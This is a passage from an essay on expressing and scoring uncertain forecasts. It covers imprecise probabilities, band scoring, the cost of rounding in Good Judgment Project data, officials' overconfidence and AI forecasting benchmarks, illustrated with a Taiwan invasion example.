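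Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use such information. In 2016, 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington read about three possible operations, including a hostage rescue. The researchers randomly varied the probability (60% or 75% in the hostage case) and each of the three aspects of confidence, and all of these affected the answers. On a seven-point scale, support for gathering more information averaged about 5.3 when the analysts said their assessment could still change substantially, whether or not they disagreed. When the analysts expected no substantial change, support averaged 5.0 if they disagreed and 4.3 if they mostly agreed. The higher support in the case of disagreement is hard to defend if nobody expects to learn anything, unless the officials suspected that the analysts were wrong about that.

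In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their confidence in all three respects. They gave the same rating for all three only 17% of the time, and the differences between the ratings varied consistently with the question. So even novices can report the three separately. Neither experiment tested whether doing so leads to better decisions.

### Does sparse evidence justify a single number?

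Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can have an imprecise probability. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce are among those who think so. They argue that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence warrants, and that some evidence doesn't warrant any single number, so a rational person's probability will sometimes be imprecise.

The best-known example of such evidence comes from Elga (2010), an opponent of imprecise probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. As the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the problem is the evidence. Levi thinks that a precise judgement in such a case would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

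Joyce adds that precise probabilities cannot represent the difference between the two coins, because both get 50%. With sets of probabilities, the tested coin gets 50% and the untested one gets 0–100%. Defenders of precise probabilities reply that a single number for each coin can still represent the difference, through how much each estimate would change after another toss.

That reply doesn't justify the common preference for betting on known odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of odds fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. Defenders of imprecise probabilities can treat these choices as rational,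 but according to Friedman and Zeckhauser, most decision theorists regard such aversion to unknown odds as misguided.

Imprecise probabilities also have problems. Someone who starts with a range of 0–100% for the claim that Beijing has already decided to invade will keep that range after any amount of inconclusive evidence, because it includes probabilities too extreme for such evidence to shift. Walley accepts this and points out that starting with a slightly narrower range avoids the problem. The width of a band is also a poor measure of the amount of evidence. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave a wide band, even though the observer knows more than before.

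Elga's objection concerns what people with imprecise probabilities would do. His own example uses bets on a claim such as rain tomorrow, but a pair of bets on Taiwan works in the same way. A forecaster may sell, for $6, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a conflict in 2028. Immediately afterwards, she may buy an identical ticket for $4. If she does both, she gains $2 whatever happens. If her probability is a single number *p*, selling is worth 6 − 100*p* dollars to her and buying is worth 100*p* − 4. Selling is attractive below 6% and buying above 4%, so she always wants to do at least one. But if her probability is 2–8%, each offer is worth anything from −$2 to +$4. She may decline the first, then decline the second, and so turn down a certain $2. Elga's argument has three premises:

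1. A rational person who knows that both offers are coming, doesn't change her mind about the conflict in between, and cares only about money will accept at least one of them.
2. If it can be rational to have an imprecise probability, there must be an acceptable rule for acting on it.
3. There is no such rule.

Elga supports the third premise by examining the candidate rules. Permissive rules let the bettor decline any offer that looks bad according to some probability in her set, so she can decline both. A strict rule, such as always betting on the midpoint, prevents this but removes the reason for having a band. If the evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 5%, it seems equally odd for it to justify a price of exactly $5 for a ticket that pays $100. Other rules require her second choice to fit her first, so that she must buy if she declined to sell. But her first choice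 doesn't change the ticket's $4 price or $100 payout, and Elga sees no reason why it should affect the decision of a person who cares only about money.

Some of Elga's critics reject the first premise. Levi had already accepted that a rational person may decline both bets, since she need not use the same probability for each. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler objects that Elga supports the premise only by appealing to intuition, and that a slightly weaker version is compatible with at least one well-known rule for imprecise probabilities.

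The third premise has fared worse. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out that a forecaster who thinks ahead will take both bets if she follows a worst-case rule, choosing whatever has the best expected result on the least favourable probability in her set. Once she has sold a ticket for $6, her worst case is 8%, at which she expects to lose $2. Buying one for $4 turns that into a certain gain of $2, so she will buy. If she doesn't sell, the worst case for buying is an expected loss of $2, so she will decline and end with nothing. She can foresee this, so she sells and then buys. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that his argument doesn't rule out the worst-case rule. He added that the rule has the strange consequence of sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information.

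Other replies appeal to the forecaster's state of mind instead of proposing a new rule. Sarah Moss argues in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) that intuitions about such sequences of choices actually support imprecise probabilities. She suggests that people identify with one precise probability when they have to act. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, interprets this as accepting a claim about the probability for the purpose of deciding. In practice, this is close to asking a forecaster for her best estimate within the band.

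The second premise is also doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a model of belief could be right even if there were no good rule for acting on it. People may face some choices in which neither option is better.

After the concession, Elga's argument no longer excludes imprecise probabilities. But their defenders still have to choose among decision rules that all have awkward results, and so does a firm that receives only a band.

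### When the band reduces to one number

A forecaster who can say how plausible each part of her band is doesn't face this problem, at least for a single decision about a single yes-or-no event. Suppose she thinks 2% and 8% are equally likely to be the right probability. The chance of a conflict is then half of 2% plus half of 8%, or 5%. Staying has an expected loss of $50 million, the same as if she were sure of 5%. For any spread, only the average probability matters, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), which concerns a medical expert system, cites a version of this result by David Spiegelhalter and Steffen Lauritzen, in which the system should ignore the imprecision and use a single mean probability for the case in hand.

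The average is the midpoint only if the spread is symmetrical, and for small probabilities it often isn't. A forecaster who says 2–8% may well mean "4%, give or take a factor of two". If she considers equal proportional changes equally likely across the band, so that 2–4% is as likely as 4–8%, the average is 4.3%. The firm should then stay, whereas at the midpoint of 5% it would be exactly at break-even.

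The shortcut also fails when the same unknown risk applies repeatedly. Suppose the yearly chance of a conflict is either 2% or 8%, with equal odds, and the firm plans to stay for ten years. The chance of at least one conflict is 18% in the first case and 57% in the second, which averages to 37%. A known yearly chance of 5% would give 40%. Years without a conflict would also be evidence for the lower rate, and after ten of them the estimate for the next year should fall from 5% to 4.1%.

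Levi would object that the forecaster cannot say how likely each probability in the band is. If she could, her belief would not be imprecise in his sense.

### Scoring a set of probabilities

The Brier and logarithmic scores are called "proper" because a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. But a forecaster whose belief is the set 2–8% has no single probability to state. The scores don't determine which number she should choose, because 2% is the best answer if the probability is 2%, and 8% is the best answer if it is 8%.

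An obvious remedy would be to let the forecaster report a band and to score the band. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no fixed score can do this properly. Under a proper score, the honest band would have to do at least as well in expectation as any other answer for every probability in the band, and better for at least one. Only a score that does not depend on the answer meets even the first condition.

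Two forecasters illustrate the reason. The first knows nothing about whether there will be a conflict, so her honest band is 0–100%, which includes certainty that there will be one and certainty that there won't. Honesty is therefore her best policy only if "0–100%" scores at least as well as any other answer, whatever happens. The second believes the probability is exactly 4%. She could also answer "0–100%" and get that top score, so honesty is her best policy only if "4%" scores just as well. The same applies to every other band, so everyone gets the same score and nobody has a reason to think before answering.

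Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane had published a similar theorem in 2012. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use it to argue that Joyce cannot keep two of his views together: that accuracy is what makes rational beliefs rational, and that sets of probabilities best represent belief.

Singh and colleagues avoid the difficulty by involving the person who will use the forecast. The user pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of whatever his decision earns, and tells her how he will turn her band into a decision, for example by averaging its ends. She then has no reason to lie. But if he averages the ends, she also has no reason to be exact, because 2–8% and 4–6% lead to the same decision and the same pay.

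So the user should tell the forecaster beforehand only how likely he is to use each weighting of the band's two ends, then pick a weighting at random after she has reported. Sometimes he will act on a figure near the low end and sometimes on one near the high end. A forecaster who believes 2–8% but reports 3–7% can then expect worse decisions from the user and less pay for herself. Singh and colleagues prove that under this scheme she does best only by reporting the band she believes.

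The proof depends on demanding conditions. The user must have some chance of drawing every possible weighting, and he must have exactly one best action for every possible probability. The firm in Taiwan doesn't meet the second condition if it can only move or stay, because moving and staying are equally good at 5%. It would also stay at both 2% and 3%, so its decision could not reveal which of these the forecaster had reported. A firm that can move any fraction of its production comes closer. The forecaster must also judge her own prospects using whatever weights the user draws, which is difficult if she had none of her own. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026), a paper on software that can give several answers when it is unsure, describes the closest work on scoring sets as mainly theoretical, without a fully worked-out procedure.

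### Inferring probabilities from vague forecasts

Most published forecasts don't give even a band. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, found a way to score such forecasts and tried it on fourteen documents about Iran, Iraq, Sudan, South Africa and terrorism: nine from the private intelligence firm Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two declassified American intelligence estimates.

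To score a document's forecasts, the researchers first list every event it forecasts, staying close to its wording and adding a time period where the document gives none. Several readers then write down the probability they think the document conveys for each event, not their own estimate, and the researchers average the answers. Other people, who have seen neither the document nor those probabilities, investigate whether each event happened. The researchers can then score the averages like any other numerical forecasts.

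A 2007 American estimate said that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. One reader took this to mean an 80% chance that they wouldn't be, another took it to mean 85%, and a third declined to answer. One investigator judged that outsiders had been a major driver and the other didn't know, so the forecast received an error of 0.83. A forecast that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq got no score. The readers' figures ranged from 30% to 70%, and the two investigators disagreed about whether it had happened.

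Overall, the readers agreed more closely than that. Across 201 events for which the same three people all gave a probability, the correlation between individual readers was 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some readers gave consistently higher probabilities than others, and the readers' averages ranged from 62% to 71%. They read most of the documents years after the events, so their knowledge of the outcomes may have influenced them. Lehner and colleagues avoided this for three Stratfor forecasts for 2011, which the readers assessed in March of that year.

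The method measures what a forecast conveys to readers, which may differ from what its author believed. This is reasonable, because readers can act only on what they understand. The choice of score is weaker. Lehner and colleagues used the absolute gap between the probability and the outcome because it is easy to understand, and they acknowledge that it is not a proper score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a gap of 0.42 if she says 30% but only 0.30 if she says 0%, so the score rewards exaggeration. The Brier score would work equally well with the same inferred probabilities.

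Anyone can apply the same procedure to a band by asking several readers which single probability they take "2–8%" to mean. It also works for a sentence like "Beijing is unlikely to move against Taiwan soon", although "move against" might be hard to interpret.

### Widening the band to escape blame

A forecaster who gives a 2–8% chance of conflict can defend herself after either outcome, by pointing to the 2% if there is no conflict and the 8% if there is. A wider band strengthens both defences. With 1–40%, she can claim afterwards that she was almost sure of peace or that she gave a serious warning of war.

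The table shows how much her Brier score improves if her critics are generous and score whichever end of the band is closer to what happened, instead of the midpoint. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Closer end, no conflict | Closer end, conflict | Midpoint, no conflict | Midpoint, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0016 | 0.92 | 0.0016 | 0.92 |
| 2–8% | 0.0004 | 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
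| 1–40% | 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.042 | 0.63 |
| 0–100% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Generous critics give a forecaster a better score whenever she widens her band, whatever happens, and a perfect score if her band is 0–100%. Checking bands for calibration has the same weakness. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, counts a set of bands as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. A hundred forecasts of 2–8% therefore pass if between two and eight of the events happen, while a hundred forecasts of 0–100% always pass.

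Scoring a band by its midpoint removes most of the advantage of giving a wide one. A forecaster who believes the probability is 4% expects a penalty of 0.038 if she says 4%, and 0.25 if she says 0–100%. But midpoint scoring misrepresents anyone whose best estimate is not in the middle of their band, and it gives 2–8% and 0–10% the same score because both have a midpoint of 5%.

The better solution is to require a best estimate inside the band, as in "4%, within a band of 2–8%", and to score only the 4%. Widening the band then doesn't improve the forecaster's score, and she does best by giving the number she believes. Levi would say that this forces some forecasters to invent a number. That objection is fair as a point about their beliefs, but the firm still has to choose between moving and staying, and the forecaster can usually pick a better number than the firm can.

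This leaves the band itself unscored, so a cautious forecaster might still make it too wide. She can make it testable by defining it, for example, as the range that she thinks has an 80% chance of containing her own estimate six months from now. After many such forecasts, anyone can check whether about 80% of the later estimates fell inside their bands. She could cheat by refusing to change her estimates, but they would then leave out whatever she had learned, and their Brier scores would be worse.

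## How much accuracy is lost by rounding forecasts

Rounding a forecast reduces its accuracy only if the discarded detail was informative. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of US intelligence. The 1,832 forecasters had each made at least 25 predictions in a tournament year between 2011 and 2015. They answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

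All participants gave their forecasts as percentages. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider bin and scored it again. With three equal bins, for example, 70%, 80% and 95% all become 83.3%. For each question, they compared a group's average Brier score before and after rounding, so a rise from 0.160 to 0.200 counted as 25% worse. Each question counted once, however many forecasts it had, because forecasts on the same question are not independent.

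They tried four scales: two bins (for "we judge that"), three bins (for confidence levels), seven equal bins (as in an older American scale), and seven unequal bins (as in the official American scale of 2015).

The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. At the end of each year it named the best 2% "superforecasters", and they generally stayed ahead in later years. The table shows how much rounding worsened each group's Brier score.

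| Group | | Brier score before rounding | US scale of 2015 | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | Mean | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| | Median | 0.121 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | Mean | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| | Median | 0.162 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | Mean | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
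| | Median | 0.100 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | Mean | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| | Median | 0.032 | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding reduced every group's accuracy on every scale, and the more accurate groups lost more. Even untrained people working alone did 15% worse on average when their forecasts were rounded into two bins. This is evidence against the view that percentages about world politics are arbitrary, because rounding away arbitrary detail should not reduce accuracy.

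### Why the official American scale costs so little

Rounding to the official American scale, though, reduced the accuracy of forecasters as a whole by less than 1%. The scale's lowest and highest ranges are only four or five percentage points wide, and forecasts tend to bunch in those ranges. In this tournament, 19% of forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%.

If the true probability of a Taiwan war is 4%, a forecast of 4% has an expected Brier score of 0.0384. Rounding the forecast adds the square of the change to that score, so a wider lowest bin can add more error by moving the forecast further.

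| Scale | 4% becomes | Added to the expected Brier score | Percentage increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US scale of 2015 | 3% | 0.0001 | 0.3% |
| Seven equal bins | 7.1% | 0.0010 | 2.6% |
| Three bins | 16.7% | 0.0160 | 42% |
| Two bins | 25% | 0.0441 | 115% |

A forecast of 6% does worse on the American scale, where it falls in the range from 5% to 20% and is rounded to the midpoint, 12.5%, about twice what the forecaster believes. Friedman and colleagues note that the scale's wide middle ranges made most forecasts slightly less accurate than seven equal bins did, though the average loss of accuracy was smaller.

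So the study is strong evidence against writing "we judge that" and against using confidence levels in place of probabilities. It is much weaker evidence against the official phrases, at least for ordinary forecasters whose readers take each phrase to mean the middle of its range.

### Why the superforecasters' percentages are so large

The 562% loss cannot mean that using two bins made the superforecasters' average score 562% worse. With two bins, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, which scores 0.0625 if it is on the right side of 50% and 0.5625 if it is on the wrong side. Their average score was 0.093, and making that 562% worse would give 0.616, which is above the two-bin maximum of 0.5625.

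The figure is an average of the percentage changes on individual questions, so a few easy questions can account for most of it. Suppose the superforecasters all give 2% to an event that doesn't happen. Their Brier score on that question is 0.0004, and rounding to 25% raises it to 0.0625, an increase of about 15,500%. Fourteen such questions in a set of 380 would produce an average loss of more than 560%, even if rounding didn't change the scores on the other 366. Yet if the superforecasters were on the wrong side of 50% a tenth of the time (a guess, for illustration), rounding would raise their overall score from 0.093 to 0.1125, which is only 21% worse.

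The medians are a better guide to a typical question. They are still large: 142% with two bins and 10% with seven equal ones.

The easy questions still matter, because a question about a Taiwan war in the next few months is one of them. If the probability is 2%, the electronics firm that stands to lose $1 billion should keep its production in Taiwan, since its expected loss of $20 million is less than the $50 million it would spend on moving. If a two-bin report leads the firm to assume 25%, it will expect to lose $250 million by staying and will move unnecessarily.

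### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

Friedman and colleagues also divided the forecasts into segments by probability and measured how rounding to seven equal bins affected accuracy in each. The superforecasters lost accuracy in every segment, and most at the ends, where their scores worsened by 86% on average and 32% at the median. For forecasters as a whole, the average Brier score also worsened in every segment, by 1.3% to 4.3%. But for forecasts below about 14% or above 86%, the median score improved by 0.5%. Rounding these extreme forecasts also improved the logarithmic score, by 7.5% at the median and 1.1% on average.

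The improvement in the Brier score may come partly from the arithmetic of the score. Unlikely events usually don't happen, and in those cases lowering a 12% forecast to 7% improves the score more than raising a 2% forecast to 7% worsens it. The logarithmic result is better evidence that ordinary forecasters' extreme estimates were too extreme, because it also appears in the average.

Rounding can help such forecasters because it does two things at once. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains a standard way of splitting the average Brier score into three parts:

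Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, so the forecaster cannot change it. Reliability measures how far the forecasts are from perfect calibration, so a lower figure is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

Rounding reduces resolution because it gives the same forecast to events with different probabilities. But it can improve reliability if the original forecasts were too extreme and rounding moves them closer to 50%. For ordinary forecasters' estimates near 0% and 100%, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

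This matters for Taiwan because nearly all forecasts of an invasion within a year fall in the lowest segment. The tournament results give good reason to take the difference between 2% and 6% seriously when it comes from a superforecaster, but the evidence for ordinary forecasters is mixed.

### Who can make finer distinctions

Friedman and colleagues measured how finely each person could judge probabilities by rounding that person's forecasts into two bins, then three, and so on. They recorded the smallest number of bins at which the median loss of accuracy was no longer statistically significant. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. In their simplest statistical model, a typical man who was not a superforecaster needed 3.6.

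Both figures are probably too low. A small loss of accuracy is harder to detect in a short record, so someone who has made few forecasts will seem to need few bins, even if they can distinguish finer probabilities. When the researchers pooled all the forecasts on each question, the questions needed 6.1 bins on average, and 42% needed more than seven.

People who had the hour of training could use about 0.6 more bins than those who hadn't, and people in teams could use about 0.5 more than those working alone. The project randomly assigned people to training and to teams, so these probably caused the differences. People who answered more questions could also use more bins, though this may only reflect their longer records.

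Education, numeracy and scores on several tests of reasoning style made no measurable difference to how much accuracy forecasters lost from rounding. These comparisons hold a person's overall Brier score constant, so they show only that among equally accurate forecasters, those with doctorates are not measurably better at fine distinctions. Other research has linked education and numeracy to better forecasting in general.

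About half of all the forecasts were multiples of ten, and another quarter were other multiples of five. Forecasters who used unrounded numbers such as 37% more often were no better at using fine distinctions, once the researchers allowed for skill and practice. Superforecasters tend to use single percentage points, according to earlier research cited in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), but using them does not make a forecaster more skilled.

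Eleven equal bins are also a poor way to measure superforecasters' precision near zero, because the lowest bin would include both 1% and 8%. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes rounding the logarithm of the odds instead. On that scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 50% to 67%. This suits rare events better, though checking whether anyone can tell 2% from 4% takes a very large number of forecasts.

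### How far the tournament applies to Taiwan

The average forecast in the tournament came 76 days before its question closed, and no question ran for several years. The researchers found broadly similar losses from rounding at each forecast horizon. That supports applying the result to a question about the next six months, like the RAND Forecasting Initiative's, but it is little evidence about an invasion before 2030 or 2035. Fine distinctions are probably worth less over such periods, because the outcome depends on elections and leaders that nobody can yet foresee.

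The subject of a question seems to matter less, since the number of bins that forecasters could use hardly varied across eleven regions and fifteen topics.

The participants were volunteers, 83% of them men and 74% of them American, with an average age of 40. Friedman and colleagues expect professionals to make distinctions at least as fine, because they have more training, work in closer teams and assess uncertainty daily. Whether they do depends largely on whether they find out how accurate their forecasts were, and a later survey of officials suggests that most don't find out.

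The tournament's forecasters gave numbers, and the researchers simulated words by rounding them, assuming that a reader takes each phrase to mean the middle of its range. The researchers had little choice, since a phrase can't be scored without a number. Actual words might lose less accuracy than the simulation suggests. The middle of the American range for "unlikely" is 32.5%, but someone who reads that an invasion next month is "unlikely" will surely assume a lower figure. Actual words might also lose more accuracy, since two readers can interpret the same phrase quite differently.

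### Overconfident officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials attending four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, for a total of 63,130 judgements.

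The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true about 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 anyone would get by answering 50% to everything, and 68% of the officials scored worse than 0.250.

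The statements that respondents thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something. But their probabilities were too extreme, which cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. About 96% of respondents would have scored better if they had moved every answer closer to 50%.

Coarse rounding helps people who are this overconfident. Only 57% of the statements that officials put at 90% were true, which gave those answers an average Brier score of about 0.354. Moving them to 75%, as two-bin rounding does, improves the score to 0.278. Moving them to 57% improves it further, to 0.245, without a coarser scale. Overconfident forecasters therefore do better to correct their percentages than to round them, since rounding helps only if the middle of the bin happens to lie in the right direction.

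Friedman gave a random subset of the officials a text, which took about two minutes to read, explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident. Those who read it averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. They still did worse than someone who answers 50% every time, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond the survey.

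The officials also tended to give too high a probability to whichever statement they read. Some surveys randomly presented either a statement or its opposite, such as that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians since 2010 than ISIS, or the reverse. The average probabilities for the two versions should have added up to 100%, but came to 110%. An analyst asked "Will China invade?" might lean towards yes for the same reason. Asking for the probability of no invasion as well, and checking that the two add up to 100%, could help.

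Most of the questions concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, so they tested knowledge as well as foresight. The officials were even more overconfident about the future, though the forecasting questions may have been harder. They also answered quickly, without research or discussion, so the results reflect their intuition rather than the quality of finished intelligence reports. Other researchers examined 1,514 forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports and found them somewhat underconfident.

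Friedman advises officials who think something unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40% than to 10%. That may be sound for statements like those in the survey, because where the survey chose at random between a statement and its opposite, about half of the statements must have been true. Wars over Taiwan are much rarer than that, and a forecaster who reached 4% by starting from how rarely such wars occur should not raise it to 40%. An overconfident forecaster can also give a rare event too high a probability, by trusting a vivid story more than the long record of peace.

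Officials were also overconfident when they used words. Some answered with the official American phrases, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false, while 12% of those they gave a "remote" chance were true. So an agency can have an excellent scale and still be wrong much more often than its phrases imply.

### AI forecasting systems

AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. The most direct evidence comes from Metaculus tournaments between a team of the ten best AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters, who answer the same questions. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer tournament, a gap so small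 that it could easily be chance.

The best individual humans may still forecast better than AI systems. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, the human team did better on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus found that many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins.

ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, gives a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several systems and the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair.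 It doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where the humans make new forecasts each season.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that AI systems are now nearly as good as skilled human forecasters. A year earlier, he thought they could not compete. He works with a company that makes one of these systems.

One way to check whether the last digit of an AI forecast means anything is to ask the system the same question several times. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) did this with forecasts of whether cancer drug trials would be completed, and the standard deviation for a typical forecast was about 2 percentage points. If forecasts about Taiwan vary as much, the same system could answer 3% one time and 5% another with the same information. The variation may well be smaller near zero, because there is less room for it. Averaging nine runs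 would cut a standard deviation of 2 points to about 0.7.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that every run shares. All the systems in that test underestimated the completion rate, with average forecasts of 66% to 71% when 75% of the trials were completed. One model, DeepSeek, answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials in its default mode and did worse than a constant forecast of the overall completion rate. A statistical correction improved its Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148, so its answers contained useful information but were far too confident, much like those of the NATO officials.

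An AI system's calibration also depends on how its developers trained it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one open model with five different scoring rules, all of which reward honest probabilities, and tested them on 965 questions about events 7 to 90 days ahead. Before training, the model's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 11.0 percentage points on average. Training with the logarithmic score reduced this gap to 4.3 points and the Brier score reduced it to 5.7, while a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% left it at 9.5. These are averages over all forecasts from 0% to 100%, so they don't show how large the gap is at 4%. A user still has reason to check a system's record on unlikely events before relying on differences of one percentage point in its forecasts.

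A precise AI forecast may also contain no information beyond a market price. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. On 26 of 122 questions, its forecast was exactly the market price.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested how common this problem is, using 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 were less accurate than the market price that ForecastBench provided, and none was demonstrably more accurate after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters and an AI system from the company Cassi came closest. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9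 by copying the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known group, reaches the conclusion in its title using data from the same benchmark.

Markets are hard to beat. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. An AI forecast of 4% for an invasion of Taiwan may not be independent of Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. A firm that wants a second opinion should run the system several times without access to those sites before comparing the average forecast with the market.

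## Stating very small probabilities

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an invasion of Taiwan next year at 0.5% and another puts it at 2%. The forecasts are 1.5 percentage points apart, as are 50% and 51.5%, but the second forecaster thinks an invasion is four times as likely. For an electronics firm that would lose $1 billion in an invasion, the expected loss is $5 million on the first forecast and $20 million on the second, so a $10 million precaution that prevents the whole loss is worth buying only on the second. At 50% and 51.5%, the expected losses are also $15 million apart, but they are $500 million and $515 million, and few precautions would cost an amount between the two.

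The band for a rare event should therefore be set by multiplying and dividing the estimate by some factor, rather than by adding and subtracting points. Three points either side of 2% gives a range of −1% to 5%, and a probability can't be negative, whereas a factor of four either way gives 0.5% to 8%. Ratios also fit the errors forecasters make about rare events, because forecasters often reach a small probability by multiplying larger ones. A forecaster might give Beijing a 10% chance of deciding to use force, a 30% chance of then choosing an invasion over a blockade, and a 50% chance of launching it within the year, which makes 1.5%. If the first figure should have been 20%, the result doubles to 3%.

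For likelier events, the ratio has to apply to the odds instead of the probability, since doubling a probability of 60% would give 120%. An event at 60% has odds of 3 to 2. Doubling those odds gives 3 to 1, or 75%, and halving them gives 3 to 4, or 43%. Below about 5%, the two methods give nearly the same result. Doubling the odds of a 2% event gives 3.9% instead of 4%.

The middle of a ratio band is the square root of the product of its ends, so the middle of 0.5–8% is 2%. If equal proportional changes are equally likely, the average is higher than the middle, as it was for the earlier band of 2–8%, and the gap grows as the band widens. The average of 0.5–8% is 2.7%. For 0.1–10%, the middle is 1% and the average is 2.1%, so a forecaster with a very wide band should say whether her best estimate is the middle or the average.

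### How the two scores treat a small error

If the true probability is 2%, a forecaster who says 5% is too high by a factor of 2.5, and one who says 0.5% is too low by a factor of four. The Brier score penalises the first error four times as much as the second. The logarithmic score penalises them almost equally. Its expected penalty for stating *q* is

0.02 × ln(0.02/*q*) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/(1 − *q*)).

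| Stated probability (truth 2%) | Added to expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0009 | 0.012 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.000225 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.0004 | infinite |

By the Brier score, calling the event impossible is a smaller mistake than saying 5%.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ because they correspond to different assumptions about who uses the forecast. A wrong forecast does harm only if it leads someone to act wrongly. Stating 0.5% when the true probability is 2% misleads only people whose break-even probability (the probability above which an action is worth its cost) lies between the two. Using the Brier score is equivalent to assuming that break-even probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so hardly any fall in that range. Using the logarithmic score is equivalent to assuming that they are spread evenly on a log-odds scale,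 with about as many between 0.5% and 1% as between 1% and 2%. The second assumption is more accurate for precautions against wars and disasters, many of which cost a small fraction of the loss they prevent.

Neither the Brier score nor the logarithmic score can quickly identify the better forecaster. The event doesn't happen on 98 questions out of 100, and on those the forecaster who said 0.5% scores slightly better than the one who correctly said 2%. The second forecaster's expected lead is very small compared with the luck of individual questions. It takes about 1,400 independent questions to reach twice its standard error under the Brier score and about 900 under the logarithmic score, which is more than any forecaster will ever answer about invasions.

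### How little a quiet record can settle

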